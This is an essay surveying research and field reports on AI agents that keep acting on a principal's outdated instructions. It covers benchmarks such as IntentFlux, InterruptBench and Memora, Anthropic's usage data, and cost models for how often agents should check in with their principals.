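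However, the fact that these institutions have lasted is only modest evidence that they work well. The British and German studies covered trials with published results, so they left out projects that sponsors abandoned after losing interest in the answer. Regulations describe what managers must do, but don't show how many portfolios still fit their owners.

The comparison is weakest where the rules depend on human judgement. Section 2.02 uses the standard of a reasonable person in the agent's position, and people in that position usually know a good deal that isn't in their instructions. At lunch, the chemist's assistant might hear her worrying about fires. An AI agent that sees only her brief and the laboratory's results would get no such warning. It could follow section 3.09 perfectly and still miss a change that everyone in her office knew about. Developers could write a similar standard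 into the published rules for their agents, but it would work only if the agents also had access to the relevant evidence. The chemist would have to let the agent read more of her correspondence, which she may not want to do.

Human agents also face penalties. An assistant who ignores the memo may have to pay for the batch, and an investment manager may lose his licence. An AI system has no money or licence of its own, so any penalty has to fall on the people who build or operate it. Under Article 54, an investment firm that gives advice or manages portfolios through an automated system already has the same responsibility for assessing suitability as it would without one. ESMA's *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* likewise define robo-advice to include automated portfolio management.

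Liability gives a firm a reason to build check-ins into its agent, mainly to prevent the mistakes that clients can discover and prove. The saver can see from his statement that he still holds too many shares. The widow may never learn that a room was available, so she cannot complain that her agent turned it down. For such decisions, a duty to report what the agent refused might protect her better than a right to compensation.

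Human projects are slow, which also gives other people time to step in. In the British trials, the most common stated reason for a change was a recommendation from an oversight committee, which accounted for 21 of the 204 changes with a stated reason. These committees meet during a trial and can notice problems that the research team has missed. An agent that finishes the equivalent stage in an afternoon leaves no time for a meeting unless it stops at an agreed point and waits for one.

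People can tolerate slow corrections to a project only because the work is slow too. Getz and colleagues found that an average of 260 days passed between a sponsor seeing the need for a protocol amendment and the last approval. An agent that worked a hundred times faster than people and kept following the old protocol during those 260 days would do 71 years of human work. To avoid this, it would have to pause the affected work as soon as somebody proposed the change, and continue only with tasks that both versions of the protocol required.

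Even after approval, an amendment has to reach everyone working from the old version. In the same data, hospitals within a trial operated under different versions of the protocol for an average of 215 days. An AI agent that divides a task among several other agents creates the same risk, since each may hold its own copy of the January brief. Software can send a correction in seconds, but this works only if the first agent has recorded which agents have a copy and checks that each has replaced it.

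## Experiments in which users change their minds

When the agent checks in with the chemist in April, it learns that she now cares more about fire safety than cost. The formula for the best check-in interval assumes that the agent then stops following her January instruction. Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents do this. Usually, a simulated user revises a request during a conversation, and a program grades the agent's answer against the final version. The researchers are looking for agents that keep following the old request. This differs from goal drift, in which an agent departs from instructions that still apply.

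### Turning a fixed task into a changing one

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, built a benchmark called IntentFlux to measure "intent drift", which happens when parts of a request that the user has replaced or withdrawn still affect the agent's answer. They take a task that an existing benchmark can already grade, such as a programming problem with a set of tests, and split it into separate requirements. The conversation starts with a set of requirements G and changes it through three kinds of edit:

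- adding a requirement g, which gives G ∪ {g}
- deleting a requirement g, which gives G \ {g}
- replacing g with g′, which gives (G \ {g}) ∪ {g′}

The edits always end at the original task, so the original grader can mark the answer.

Outdated information takes two forms. A variant is a plausible wrong value that the user later replaces with the right one, and a decoy is an extra requirement that the user later withdraws. The researchers keep a decoy only if obeying it would change the grade, because otherwise an agent could go on following a withdrawn instruction and still get full marks.

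Suppose the original task is to write a function that returns the three largest numbers in a list, largest first. The conversation might change the requirements like this:

| Edit | Requirements now in force |
|---|---|
| Start with a variant | Return the five largest numbers |
| Add a requirement | Five largest, in descending order |
| Add a decoy | Five largest, in descending order, skipping negative numbers |
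| Replace the variant | Three largest, in descending order, skipping negative numbers |
| Delete the decoy | Three largest, in descending order |

For the list −4, 8, −9, −1, −6, the right answer is 8, −1, −4. An agent that still follows the old number returns all five, and an agent that still skips negative numbers returns only 8. Grader tests with only positive numbers would miss the second mistake, so the researchers would have to discard that decoy.

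An agent can also stop following the withdrawn instruction and still get the answer wrong. While it was skipping negative numbers, it may have written the function to start with three zeros and replace them with any larger numbers it found. That works as long as negative numbers don't count. After the withdrawal, the agent deletes the line that skips them but keeps the zeros, so the function returns 8, 0, 0. Nothing in the code mentions the old instruction, but the zeros were chosen because of it. Zhang and colleagues point out that such leftovers can look perfectly consistent to an agent rereading its own work. The chemist's agent could make the same mistake by ranking electrolytes for fire safety but considering only those that passed its cost screening in January.

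### How much the revisions cost

In the main experiment, eight models attempted 125 tasks in programming, maths, databases, function calls, describing data and summarising documents. Each model received the final request all at once and also had to work it out from conversations at three levels of difficulty. The easy conversations had at most one variant per requirement and one decoy, and the hard ones had up to five of each. After the last edit, the user asked for the answer without restating the request. The table gives the share of tasks that earned full marks.

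| Model | Whole request at once | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59% | 34% | 24% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58% | 37% | 38% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 38% | 32% | 26% |
| GLM 5.2 | 58% | 37% | 30% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61% | 38% | 26% | 22% |
| HY3 | 59% | 33% | 30% | 20% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 64% | 45% | 31% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 59% | 29% | 24% | 23% |

The first column understates the models' ability because 42 of the tasks involve describing data or summarising documents, where full marks are very rare. Gemini 3.5 Flash never got full marks on these tasks in either condition. On the other 83 tasks, it solved 79 (95%) when it saw the whole request and 33 (40%) in the hard conversations.

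Harder conversations were also longer, averaging 37 turns in the hard condition and 13 in the easy one across a larger set of 627 tasks. To check whether length alone explained the lower scores, Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3.5-122B work through conversations with the same number of turns but no revisions. The user stated the final request at the start and then kept confirming that nothing had changed. The average score, which includes partial credit, was 0.734 in these conversations, compared with 0.778 for a single message and 0.469 with revisions.

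The control rules out length as the main cause overall, but not for every kind of task. On the maths problems, the model scored 0.667 both with and without revisions, down from 0.952 for a single message. The extra turns explain that whole loss, apparently because the model settled on an answer too early. The control also gives the agent every requirement at the start, while the changing conversations reveal some of them later, which could explain part of the difference between 0.734 and 0.469.

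A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the agent followed an outdated instruction. When the researchers inspected conversations with deletions, they found that agents had often correctly left the deleted requirement out of the final answer. In function calls, a common mistake was to put the new value in the wrong place, such as changing the order date when told to change the delivery date.

### Summaries and lists of current requirements

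Long-running agents often summarise their history to keep it within the amount of text a model can read. A summary could also remove outdated instructions. Zhang and colleagues tested two existing systems that compress the conversation on the medium conversations, again with Qwen3.5-122B. One scored 0.354 and the other 0.392, against 0.367 with no help. (Scores for this model vary between sets of runs, so 0.367 is not comparable with the 0.469 above.) A summary can accurately record that the user asked for five numbers and later for three, but the agent must still work out which request is current while solving the problem.

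Their own system, StateForge, uses a separate model, called a tracker, to update a list of current requirements after every message, before the agent answers. The tracker distinguishes what the user said from what the agent inferred, so when the user withdraws a requirement, it can also remove any inferences based on it. The system places the list just before the user's latest message, and a final check makes sure the answer has the right format. StateForge raised the average score from 0.367 to 0.467.

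It is less clear that the list itself produced the benefit. In separate runs, the researchers replaced the list with a plain recap of the conversation, keeping the number of model calls and the text budget the same. The recap scored 0.441 and the full system 0.428, a difference well within what chance could produce. The benefit may come from having a model review the conversation after each message, whatever form its notes take.

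Trackers make mistakes, so the researchers also supplied the true final list. The score rose only to 0.549, which recovers less than half of the loss from 0.778 to 0.367. The agent still sees the old conversation, including everything it wrote while following requirements that no longer apply. It also gets the list only at the last step, when it may already have a nearly finished answer based on those requirements. The experiment doesn't show which of these matters more.

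This suggests that a principal may correct her instructions more effectively by starting over with a new agent than by sending another message. If the chemist wrote out her current requirements and gave them to a fresh agent, she would come closer to the condition in which models scored 0.778. She could include the laboratory's measurements, which are still true, and leave out the old rankings and plans. But she might also lose conclusions that were still sound.

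Restating the request helped in a more practical test, where Qwen3.5-122B used tools to complete 100 tasks such as arranging deliveries and travel. It scored 0.697 with a fixed request, 0.594 when the request changed, and 0.720 when the user restated everything at the end. It got full marks on 19% of tasks in all three conditions, so the scores differed only in partial credit. This is another reason to show the principal her whole brief at some check-ins, so she can restate it.

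The model that keeps such a list can be small, since a tracker with 9 billion parameters did about as well as one with 122 billion. The researchers also trained a 35-billion-parameter model to keep track of changes in its own reasoning, without an outside system. This raised its score from 0.296 to 0.461, but its score on fixed requests fell from 0.745 to 0.718.

### Revising a detail and changing the task

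Other experiments find much smaller losses. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) also works backwards from tasks with known answers, but it separates three kinds of change. The user may reveal a detail late, revise a detail, or switch to a task that shares some details with the previous one, such as booking a restaurant after searching for one. The table shows the share of tasks that GPT-5.5 solved when each kind of change happened twice.

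| | Maths | Database queries | Web research | Fixing software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole request at once | 99% | 80% | 65% | 86% |
| Details revealed late | 96% | 76% | 46% | 80% |
| Details revised | 97% | 77% | 61% | 90% |
| Task switched | 87.5% | 65% | 62% | 82% |
| All three (six changes) | 80.5% | 71% | 57% | 80% |

Revising two details lowered GPT-5.5's score by at most four percentage points, and its apparent gain in fixing software was two tasks out of fifty. Switching the task hurt performance most in maths and database queries. When Tack and colleagues asked the older GPT-5.1 to describe what the user currently wanted, a judge marked its descriptions right 96–98% of the time after revisions but only 82–89% after switches.

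By this measure, the chemist's message should be fairly easy to follow, because it changes only one criterion of the task. The widow's may be harder, because her agent would have to switch from arranging care at home to arranging a move, while remembering her medicines, doctor and budget.

These results are hard to reconcile with IntentFlux, whose easy conversations contained on average about one variant and fewer than one decoy, yet lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score by 25 percentage points. The two papers' results agree on maths, where revisions added nothing to the loss in IntentFlux's control experiment, but clearly disagree on database queries. One possible reason is that Tack's conversations had only three turns, which left the agent little time to build on a detail before it changed. Another is that IntentFlux selects decoys for their power to change the grade. Neither group ran its models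 on the other's conversations, so these explanations remain guesses.

The studies agree that reminding the agent of the current request only partly solves the problem. On database queries with two task switches, a full and correct reminder at every turn raised GPT-5.5's score from 65% to 75%, still short of the 80% it reached with a single message.

Tack and colleagues also tested several generations of OpenAI's models. On maths with all six changes, GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.5 showed no progress, scoring 82%, 83% and 80.5%. On web research they scored 34%, 50% and 57%. On software fixes, GPT-5.1 used all 100 tool calls allowed per turn, mostly to search through files, and solved nothing, while GPT-5.5 solved 80%. Newer models seem to cope much better with changes in long practical tasks, although some of that progress comes from greater skill at the tasks themselves.

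### Interrupting an agent at work

The chemist's agent will already have acted on her old instruction when the new one arrives. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao et al., 2026) tests this situation with 165 tasks on simulated websites, including a shop, a forum and a map. In its benchmark, InterruptBench, the agent works on an incomplete or mistaken request until it has taken about 60% of the steps it would have taken uninterrupted. The user then adds, corrects or withdraws a requirement, and the website stays as the agent left it.

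After a correction, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 54% of the tasks, compared with 2% when it never received the correction. Mistral Large 3 completed 18%. It is unclear how much of the remaining failure comes from the interruption, because Zou and colleagues did not run the same agents on the complete request from the start. Some of the tasks may have been too hard for the agents even without an interruption.

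In one case, an agent comparing walking and driving times to a university has already entered the city centre as the starting point when the user asks to start from a museum instead. In a failed run, the agent acknowledges the message but leaves the old starting point in the form, so the site calculates the wrong times. In a successful run, it changes the form and recalculates the route. The agent's reply is therefore poor evidence that it has adapted, so after the chemist's message, someone should check the laboratory's open orders as well as the reply.

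The timing of the interruption affected models differently. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 47% of tasks when the interruption came a fifth of the way through and 57% when it came four-fifths of the way through. DeepSeek-V3.1's success rate fell from 30% to 24%. A capable agent may reuse more of its earlier work, while a weaker one may have more to sort out.

Another benchmark, EvolIF, from *One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025), measures how long a model can keep up with changing instructions. The user adds, changes and removes requirements about the form of an answer, switches topics and sometimes returns to an old one. The conversation ends after three failures in a row. GPT-5 did best, averaging 14 fully correct answers in conversations of about 19 turns. After a wrong answer, however, it got the next one right only 29% of the time. A principal who notices that her agent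 has missed a change may therefore have to correct it more than once.

That affects how often to check in. Suppose that each correction fails to take hold with probability f, and that the principal notices at the next check-in and repeats it. The old instruction then survives for an average of f/(1 − f) extra check-in intervals. With the earlier symbols, the cost per month becomes

c/Δ + wλΔ × (1/2 + f/(1 − f)).

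If a quarter of corrections fail, each change of preference spoils two-thirds more work for the same interval between check-ins. In the $1,000 case, the best interval falls from one month to about 24 days. Asking the agent to show what it has changed on the same day as the correction would probably be cheaper than checking in more often. If nobody notices that a correction failed, the agent may follow the old instruction until the task ends, however many check-ins there are.

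### Old instructions in an agent's memory

An agent that works for months can't keep every message in context. It stores notes and looks them up later, so it can retrieve an instruction long after the user has withdrawn it. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) introduces Memora, a benchmark that tests for this. It simulates conversations between an assistant and ten invented users over a week, a month and a quarter. In the longest version, each user has about 2,000 conversations, and an average of 15 updates or deletions precede each question, compared with at most three in earlier benchmarks.

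Most memory tests ask only whether the answer contains the right facts. Memora also checks whether it leaves out the outdated ones. If P is the share of current facts that the answer includes and F is the share of outdated facts that it avoids, the score is

P − v × (1 − F), or zero if that is negative,

where v is the number of outdated facts divided by the number of all facts checked. Suppose the widow's agent writes a plan that should reflect three current facts and ignore her old refusal of care homes. If it includes all four, an ordinary test gives it full marks and Memora gives it 0.75. Even that seems generous, since the one outdated fact could lead the agent to turn down a room. The penalty depends on how many old facts the agent uses, not on how much harm they do.

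Uddin and colleagues found that models often reused outdated memories, and that six memory-management systems helped only slightly. However, all six systems used GPT-4o-mini to write their answers, while the models tested without such systems included the much newer GPT-5.2, so the memory systems may be better than these results suggest.

*Supersede* (2026) found that agents with limited memory can read an update correctly but fail to keep it current as the conversation grows. Neither a larger model nor a larger memory closed the gap. Training helped more, nearly doubling a small model's accuracy on updates it had not seen before. The finding about model size fits IntentFlux, where all eight models scored between 18% and 26% in the hard condition, but not InterruptBench, where stronger models did much better. The tests may measure different skills, since an agent on a website also has to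 repair what it has already done.

In *IACM-RL*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to keep a record of the user's current goal, the confirmed details and any unanswered questions. If a user sets an alarm for 7:00 and then changes it to 6:30, the model keeps the old time but marks it as stale. Across nine measures, it averaged 64.0, compared with 61.5 for a model trained on the same tasks without such a record. When users modified a request, the gain in accuracy was 0.5 percentage points with familiar tools and 4.7 with unfamiliar ones.

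The record helped more when the conversation contained distractions. Adding three irrelevant messages cut the model's accuracy from 82% to 34% without a record, and from 83% to 51% with one. Irrelevant messages may be a bigger problem than a change of mind, at least for a small model.

Zhu and colleagues also trained a version whose record stayed frozen after the first message, which comes close to building the stationarity assumption into an agent. Its score on customer-service tasks for a shop fell from 34.2 to 8.8, but it did about as well as the normal version on several other measures. The frozen record also left out the results of the agent's own actions, so the drop can't be due entirely to changes in what the user wanted.

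StateForge removes old requirements from its list, whereas this model keeps and labels them. Over several months, the agent will need the old versions, because the saver may return to his original plan and somebody may have to judge why he left it. But the results with a perfect list suggest that old material can still do harm when the agent sees it. A reasonable compromise would be to store dated old versions in a separate file that the agent opens only when needed.

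### Changes the user does not announce

In all of these experiments the user tells the agent about each change. A principal may not think to do so, especially if her wishes have shifted gradually. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this case with a benchmark called Drift-Bench++. The simulated user starts with an unclear or mistaken request, and what she wants may later change without her fully telling the agent. She may change her mind as she loses patience, or because one of the agent's questions makes her reconsider. Each question uses up some of her patience, and a proposal she rejects uses up more. Once she has too little left, the agent has to act on what it knows.

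The tests used an online shop and customer service for a retailer and an airline. The table shows how often agents built on DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeded after a change.

| | Never asks | Best method with questions |
|---|---|---|
| Online shop | 46% | 53% |
| Retail customer service | 33% | 62% |
| Airline customer service | 29% | 41% |

These results are direct evidence that asking helps when a preference may have changed without the user saying so. Asking helped most in retail customer service, where the agent's actions change orders. The airline results varied considerably between runs, so the size of the airline gain is uncertain.

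Asking did not always lead the agent to the new goal. In the online shop, the agent that never asked had the highest rate of failures that matched an old goal, at 9.7%. The method with the lowest rate, 4.4%, also completed the fewest tasks overall, so an agent can abandon an old goal without discovering the new one.

Zhang and colleagues compared their simulation with 16,596 separate real sessions that a company collected from its commercial agent over ten weeks. Among the sessions that two automated judges classified the same way, 23.7% showed some mismatch between the request and what the user wanted. Many of these mismatches would be misunderstandings rather than changes of mind.

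### Differences from a delegation that lasts for months

None of these tests follows a single delegation over real weeks. Memora's conversations are dated months apart, but a computer generates them and the model can read them in one session. In the other simulations, a user may change her mind several times within minutes. The hard IntentFlux conversations contain nearly five outdated items on average, while the chemist changes one thing in three months. In that respect, the tests probably underestimate how well agents would do. But her agent will also have built three months of plans, notes and orders on the old instruction, far more than an agent in these tests has to undo.

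The simulated users are also unusually decisive. Their last instruction is always the right one, so an agent scores best by obeying it at once. An agent that did this for the saver would sell his shares after his first frightened message. People sometimes reverse their answers within days, so a good test would include requests that the user soon regrets and give the agent credit for checking before it does anything irreversible.

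Most of the tests grade only the final result. The chemist's agent would get full marks on such a test even if it ordered a third batch of cheap electrolyte before writing an excellent report on fire safety. A longer experiment would also have to count what the agent spent, signed or turned down between the user's change of mind and the correction.

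## What is seen of agents that run for weeks or months

Simulated users change their minds within minutes, so tests that use them can't measure how long real agents run without hearing from the people they work for. Companies that sell agents have some data on this, and a few people who leave agents running for long periods have described what happens.

### How often agents hear from people

The most detailed figures are for Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures the length of turns. A turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn took about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns took over 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in late September. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns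 to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions. A typical session had four turns, and the agent took about ten actions per user message.

If a goal changes at a rate of λ = 0.05 per month, the chance that it changes during a 45-minute turn is about 1 in 20,000, so an agent that works in turns of this length can treat its instructions as fixed until the user's next message.

Both studies cover interactive sessions, though, and the second excludes a substantial amount of non-interactive use, where most agents that run for weeks would be. A brief can also stay in use much longer than a turn lasts. A developer might write project rules in March that the agent rereads at the start of every session until October. Each session would look short in the data, although the rules would be seven months old by the end.

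Users change requirements while the agent works. New users interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%, and 5% of all interruptions were to change the requirements. If that share is the same for both groups, new users changed the requirements about once in 400 turns and experienced users about once in 220. At the median of 45 seconds a turn, an experienced user would do so about once in three hours of the agent's work, though the true interval is probably longer because a few long turns raise the average above the median. Few of these revisions can be lasting changes of goal, or λ would be thousands of times higher than any estimate from surveys or projects. More likely, users see a result and notice something they forgot to ask for.

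Experienced users also let the agent act without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving everything to watching and stepping in. That may work well for a programmer with the agent's output on his screen, but the widow will not be watching while her agent fills in forms.

The same study examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions over several months would take eight that it could not undo, and asking before each one would take little of its principal's time. However, nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can reverse most mistakes, and Claude classified single actions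 without seeing the whole task. The share of irreversible actions is probably higher for an agent that signs care contracts or buys annuities.

### Waiting for people

Anthropic's staff now direct more agents than they can follow. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August 2026, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. With so many agents per person, the agents' questions queue up, and each one takes up more time than the minute needed to answer it.

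Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports from this research that agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, instead reports that waiting for people accounts for 80% of session delays. The first claim means that an agent works for about two hours of a ten-hour session, but the second doesn't establish how long it works. Under both claims, waiting for people delays agents more than anything else does.

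Waiting for the principal is the safest kind of wait, because it ends with a message from her. When the chemist's agent waits three weeks for the laboratory, the reply comes from someone who doesn't know what she now wants.

### What METR's time horizons measure

Time horizons have grown much faster than turns. To calculate an agent's time horizon, METR estimates how long a human expert would take on each of more than a hundred software tasks and runs the agent on each task six times. It then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and finds the human time at which that chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that a time horizon is not how long an agent can act by itself. It measures how long the work takes a human, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

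As of May 2026, METR considered any time-horizon estimate above 16 hours unreliable because its test suite had too few long tasks. In November it published an update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds tasks that would take people far longer, and some that are more open-ended.

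Longer tasks alone would not show how agents cope with a changed goal. The original suite has the stationarity assumption built in, because each task comes with complete instructions and automatic scoring, and nobody's wishes can change halfway through. METR also counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that rule, the widow's agent does only short tasks, such as booking a carer or filling in a form, although it may do them for years under one brief.

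The open-ended tasks are more like recognising that a principal would no longer want something, because both take judgement that nobody can check automatically. According to Newsroom America, AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress in coding may therefore not carry over to recognising such changes, although neither task tests this directly.

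Agents also seem to manage shorter tasks in everyday work than on benchmarks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal data from Google and OpenAI to find the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. That length was about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Part of the gap comes from how METR times its tasks, since a skilled programmer who is new to a field can take up to ten times as long as an expert in it.

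Unreliability can help an agent learn that its user's preferences have changed, because she keeps coming back to correct it and can then mention that she wants something else. In Anthropic's data, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, over six times the share that changed the requirements. As agents improve, users will have fewer of these opportunities. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

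A principal's goals change just as often when her agent is reliable as when it is not. If she checks on the agent only often enough to catch its errors, a very reliable agent could follow an outdated instruction for longer than an unreliable one. An agent that rarely fails therefore still needs scheduled check-ins to find out whether her goals have changed, at an interval that depends on λ and the value of the work.

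### An agent that orders stock

*Long-horizon agents and durable execution* describes how developers build agents that spend most of a task waiting. Under durable execution, the software that runs the agent saves the result of every step that involves the outside world. If the agent's process crashes, the program restarts from the beginning and uses the saved results instead of repeating completed steps.

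The article's stock-ordering agent waits two days for a manager's approval and three weeks for the parts. If the process crashes a week after the order, the restarted agent can see from its record that the manager approved the price and the supplier has the order, so it keeps waiting. Without the record, it might ask the manager again or order the parts twice.

The saved approval records what the manager decided that day, so the agent cannot learn from it whether he would decide the same now. The article distinguishes durable from correct, and lists changes that happen during a wait among the problems that durability does not solve. Its examples are mostly changed circumstances, such as a supplier who raises the price after the order, asks a question or never replies.

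Suppose instead that the company's goal changes from buying the cheapest parts to favoring nearby suppliers, even if they charge more. The table shows where the agent could learn about this change.

| Step | Changed circumstances it could notice | Where a changed goal could appear |
|---|---|---|
| The part falls below its reserve level | Faster use of the part | Nowhere, since somebody set the level earlier |
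| Collect quotes and choose a supplier | New prices and delivery dates | Nowhere, since the agent ranks quotes by the old rule |
| Wait two days for approval of the price | A quote that expires | In the manager's reply, if he thinks to mention it |
| Place the order | A higher price | In a last question before the company is committed |
| Wait three weeks for delivery | Delays, questions, silence | In a message that somebody sends unprompted |

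The agent routinely hears from its principal only when it requests approval, and the reply concerns the price. A manager who sees a fair price may approve it without asking why the agent passed over a nearby supplier. The agent could include its reason in the request, for example "chosen as the cheapest of four quotes; the nearest supplier costs 6% more". This would add a few seconds to a check-in that has to happen anyway, and would let the manager notice that the rule is out of date.

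For a single order, the risk is modest. At λ = 0.05, the goal has about a 4% chance of changing in the 23 days between the request for approval and delivery. But the agent will reorder parts under the same rule for as long as the company uses it, and over two years the chance of at least one change is 70%. The designer could give each approval an expiry date, so that a restarted agent would ask again if the approval had expired. If an unwanted order would cost $10,000 and a question costs $25, then under the rule for irreversible steps, the agent asks whenever the manager's last message is more than a day and a half old.

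Examples for developers rarely provide for changes in what the principal wants. Cloudflare's documentation describes a project manager agent that runs for weeks or months. It checks deadlines every morning and collects progress from the agents under it every half-hour. In the basic version, each task's record has fields for the due date and completion time but not for when somebody last confirmed that the task was still wanted, though adding one would take a line of code.

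### Two accounts from people who use them

*I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (Holloran, 2026) describes a setup that has run since the summer. Five times a day, a small computer starts a Claude Code session that works on eight of Holloran's code repositories. The session first repairs failing builds, then responds to his comments, then works through the requests he has filed in order of priority, and finally turns follow-up ideas from its earlier work into new requests. Other agents write the code, and a separate model reviews every change without seeing the reasoning of the agent that wrote it. Holloran then decides whether to merge the change, since the agents' account doesn't have permission to merge.

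A changed goal would do little damage here. If Holloran no longer wanted a feature, he could decline to merge it and lose only the cost of the computing. The agents also seldom get far ahead of him. One run in November produced 36 changes, and he merged 33 of them within a few hours.

Two parts of the arrangement could still keep the agents working on an old goal. A request he marked urgent in August stays ahead of less urgent ones from November until the agents finish it or he remembers to withdraw it. The agents also develop new requests from their own earlier work, so the projects could drift, as clinical trials sometimes do, through a series of sensible changes in a direction he never chose. Reviewing 36 changes separately would probably not reveal the drift, but occasionally listing each project's purpose might.

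When the agents reach a decision that is Holloran's to make, they write it in a file of numbered questions instead of guessing. This works for decisions they recognise as open. A request he filed in August but no longer wants looks settled, so they would have no reason to add it to the file.

Digiday's *At S4 Capital's Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days* reports that an advertising group's coding agents work unsupervised for 36 to 48 hours, and for several days on larger projects. Staff write the requirements before a run. The agents then divide the work, test their code against the original requirements and review one another's work. Wesley ter Haar, the executive in charge of AI at Monks, said agents had run for that long without making mistakes.

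If the goal changed during a run, nothing in this arrangement would reveal it. Every test would pass, and each agent would confirm that the others had met the requirements, yet the agents could still deliver something that nobody wanted. For a two-day run the risk is small, about 1 in 300 at λ = 0.05, and Monks can reasonably accept it. The people return at the end of the run and can write new requirements for the next one.

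The group's next plans carry more risk. It is adapting the system to social media and performance marketing, where agents wait for events such as a trend or a run of comments and then respond. These runs have no natural end. Engagement figures will replace the requirements as the standard for the agents' work, but they measure what the audience responds to, and a client may come to want a different audience. If a brand that used to joke with teenagers decided to appeal to their parents, the old jokes could still get high engagement.

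Ter Haar also said that two-week cycles of work, which used to include a meeting every morning, now take two days. If a cycle had ten working days, the agents now do about five times as much in a day. If meeting daily was right before, the square-root formula would now put meetings about eleven hours apart. Monks is discussing whether to slow its staff down so that they contribute their own views. Slowing down would also give them time to notice that they want something else.

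### Judgements made two days later

None of these accounts shows whether the people involved were still satisfied later. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure this for ordinary chatbots. Eight people installed a browser extension for two weeks. After a conversation about one of nine topics, such as travel or shopping, the extension asked them to rate the chatbot's answers on a five-point scale. If they later opened an email that closely matched the conversation, such as a booking confirmation for a trip, it showed them the old exchange and asked them to rate it again. Participants rated 71 of the 182 conversations both times, on average 44 hours apart.

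| | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 |

Participants' ratings of the answers fell on all five measures, but only the fall in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), which is weak evidence when five measures are tested. All 29 changes in the clarity ratings were downward. That would be overwhelming evidence if the changes were independent, but the p-value was 0.068. The test probably compared the eight participants rather than the 71 pairs of ratings, so a few people may account for most of the changes. Also, 69% of the conversations were about homework.

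The interviews are more informative. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that it had been repealed. Another followed a recipe and found parts of it confusing and the meal smaller than expected. A third used a travel itinerary to choose sights and hotels but found its prices less reliable. All three still wanted what they had wanted before (correct policy information, a good dinner and a workable trip), but they had learned more about the answer they received. Under the distinctions that apply to the saver's message, this is new knowledge about the means, and a method that recorded only the two ratings would misclassify it as a changed preference.

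The study therefore gives no estimate of λ, but it is relevant to when an agent should ask for approval. If the chemist's agent requests approval for the next stage in the same message as its report, her answer will depend largely on how convincing the report is. A few days later, she will have checked some of the figures and shown the report to colleagues. The agent could send the report immediately and delay the irreversible steps until she has had time to use it.

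### Training agents to ask

Developers influence how often agents ask questions, both through training and through the software around the model. Anthropic says that it trains Claude to "ask clarifying questions when facing ambiguous tasks", and recommends that other developers do the same. In its data, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When Claude Code stopped by itself, it did so 35% of the time to offer a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 11% to get approval before acting. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

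Questions of this kind can clarify a badly stated brief, but they are less likely to uncover a stale instruction, which may be clear. "Find the cheapest workable electrolyte" is no more ambiguous in April than it was in January, so an agent that looks for ambiguity will find no reason to ask. It would have to consider the instruction's age and the cost of acting on it wrongly. If a batch costs $5,000 and a question costs $25, then at λ = 0.05 the agent should ask whenever it last heard from the chemist more than three days ago. Since each batch takes three weeks, it should ask before nearly every order, however clear her instructions are.
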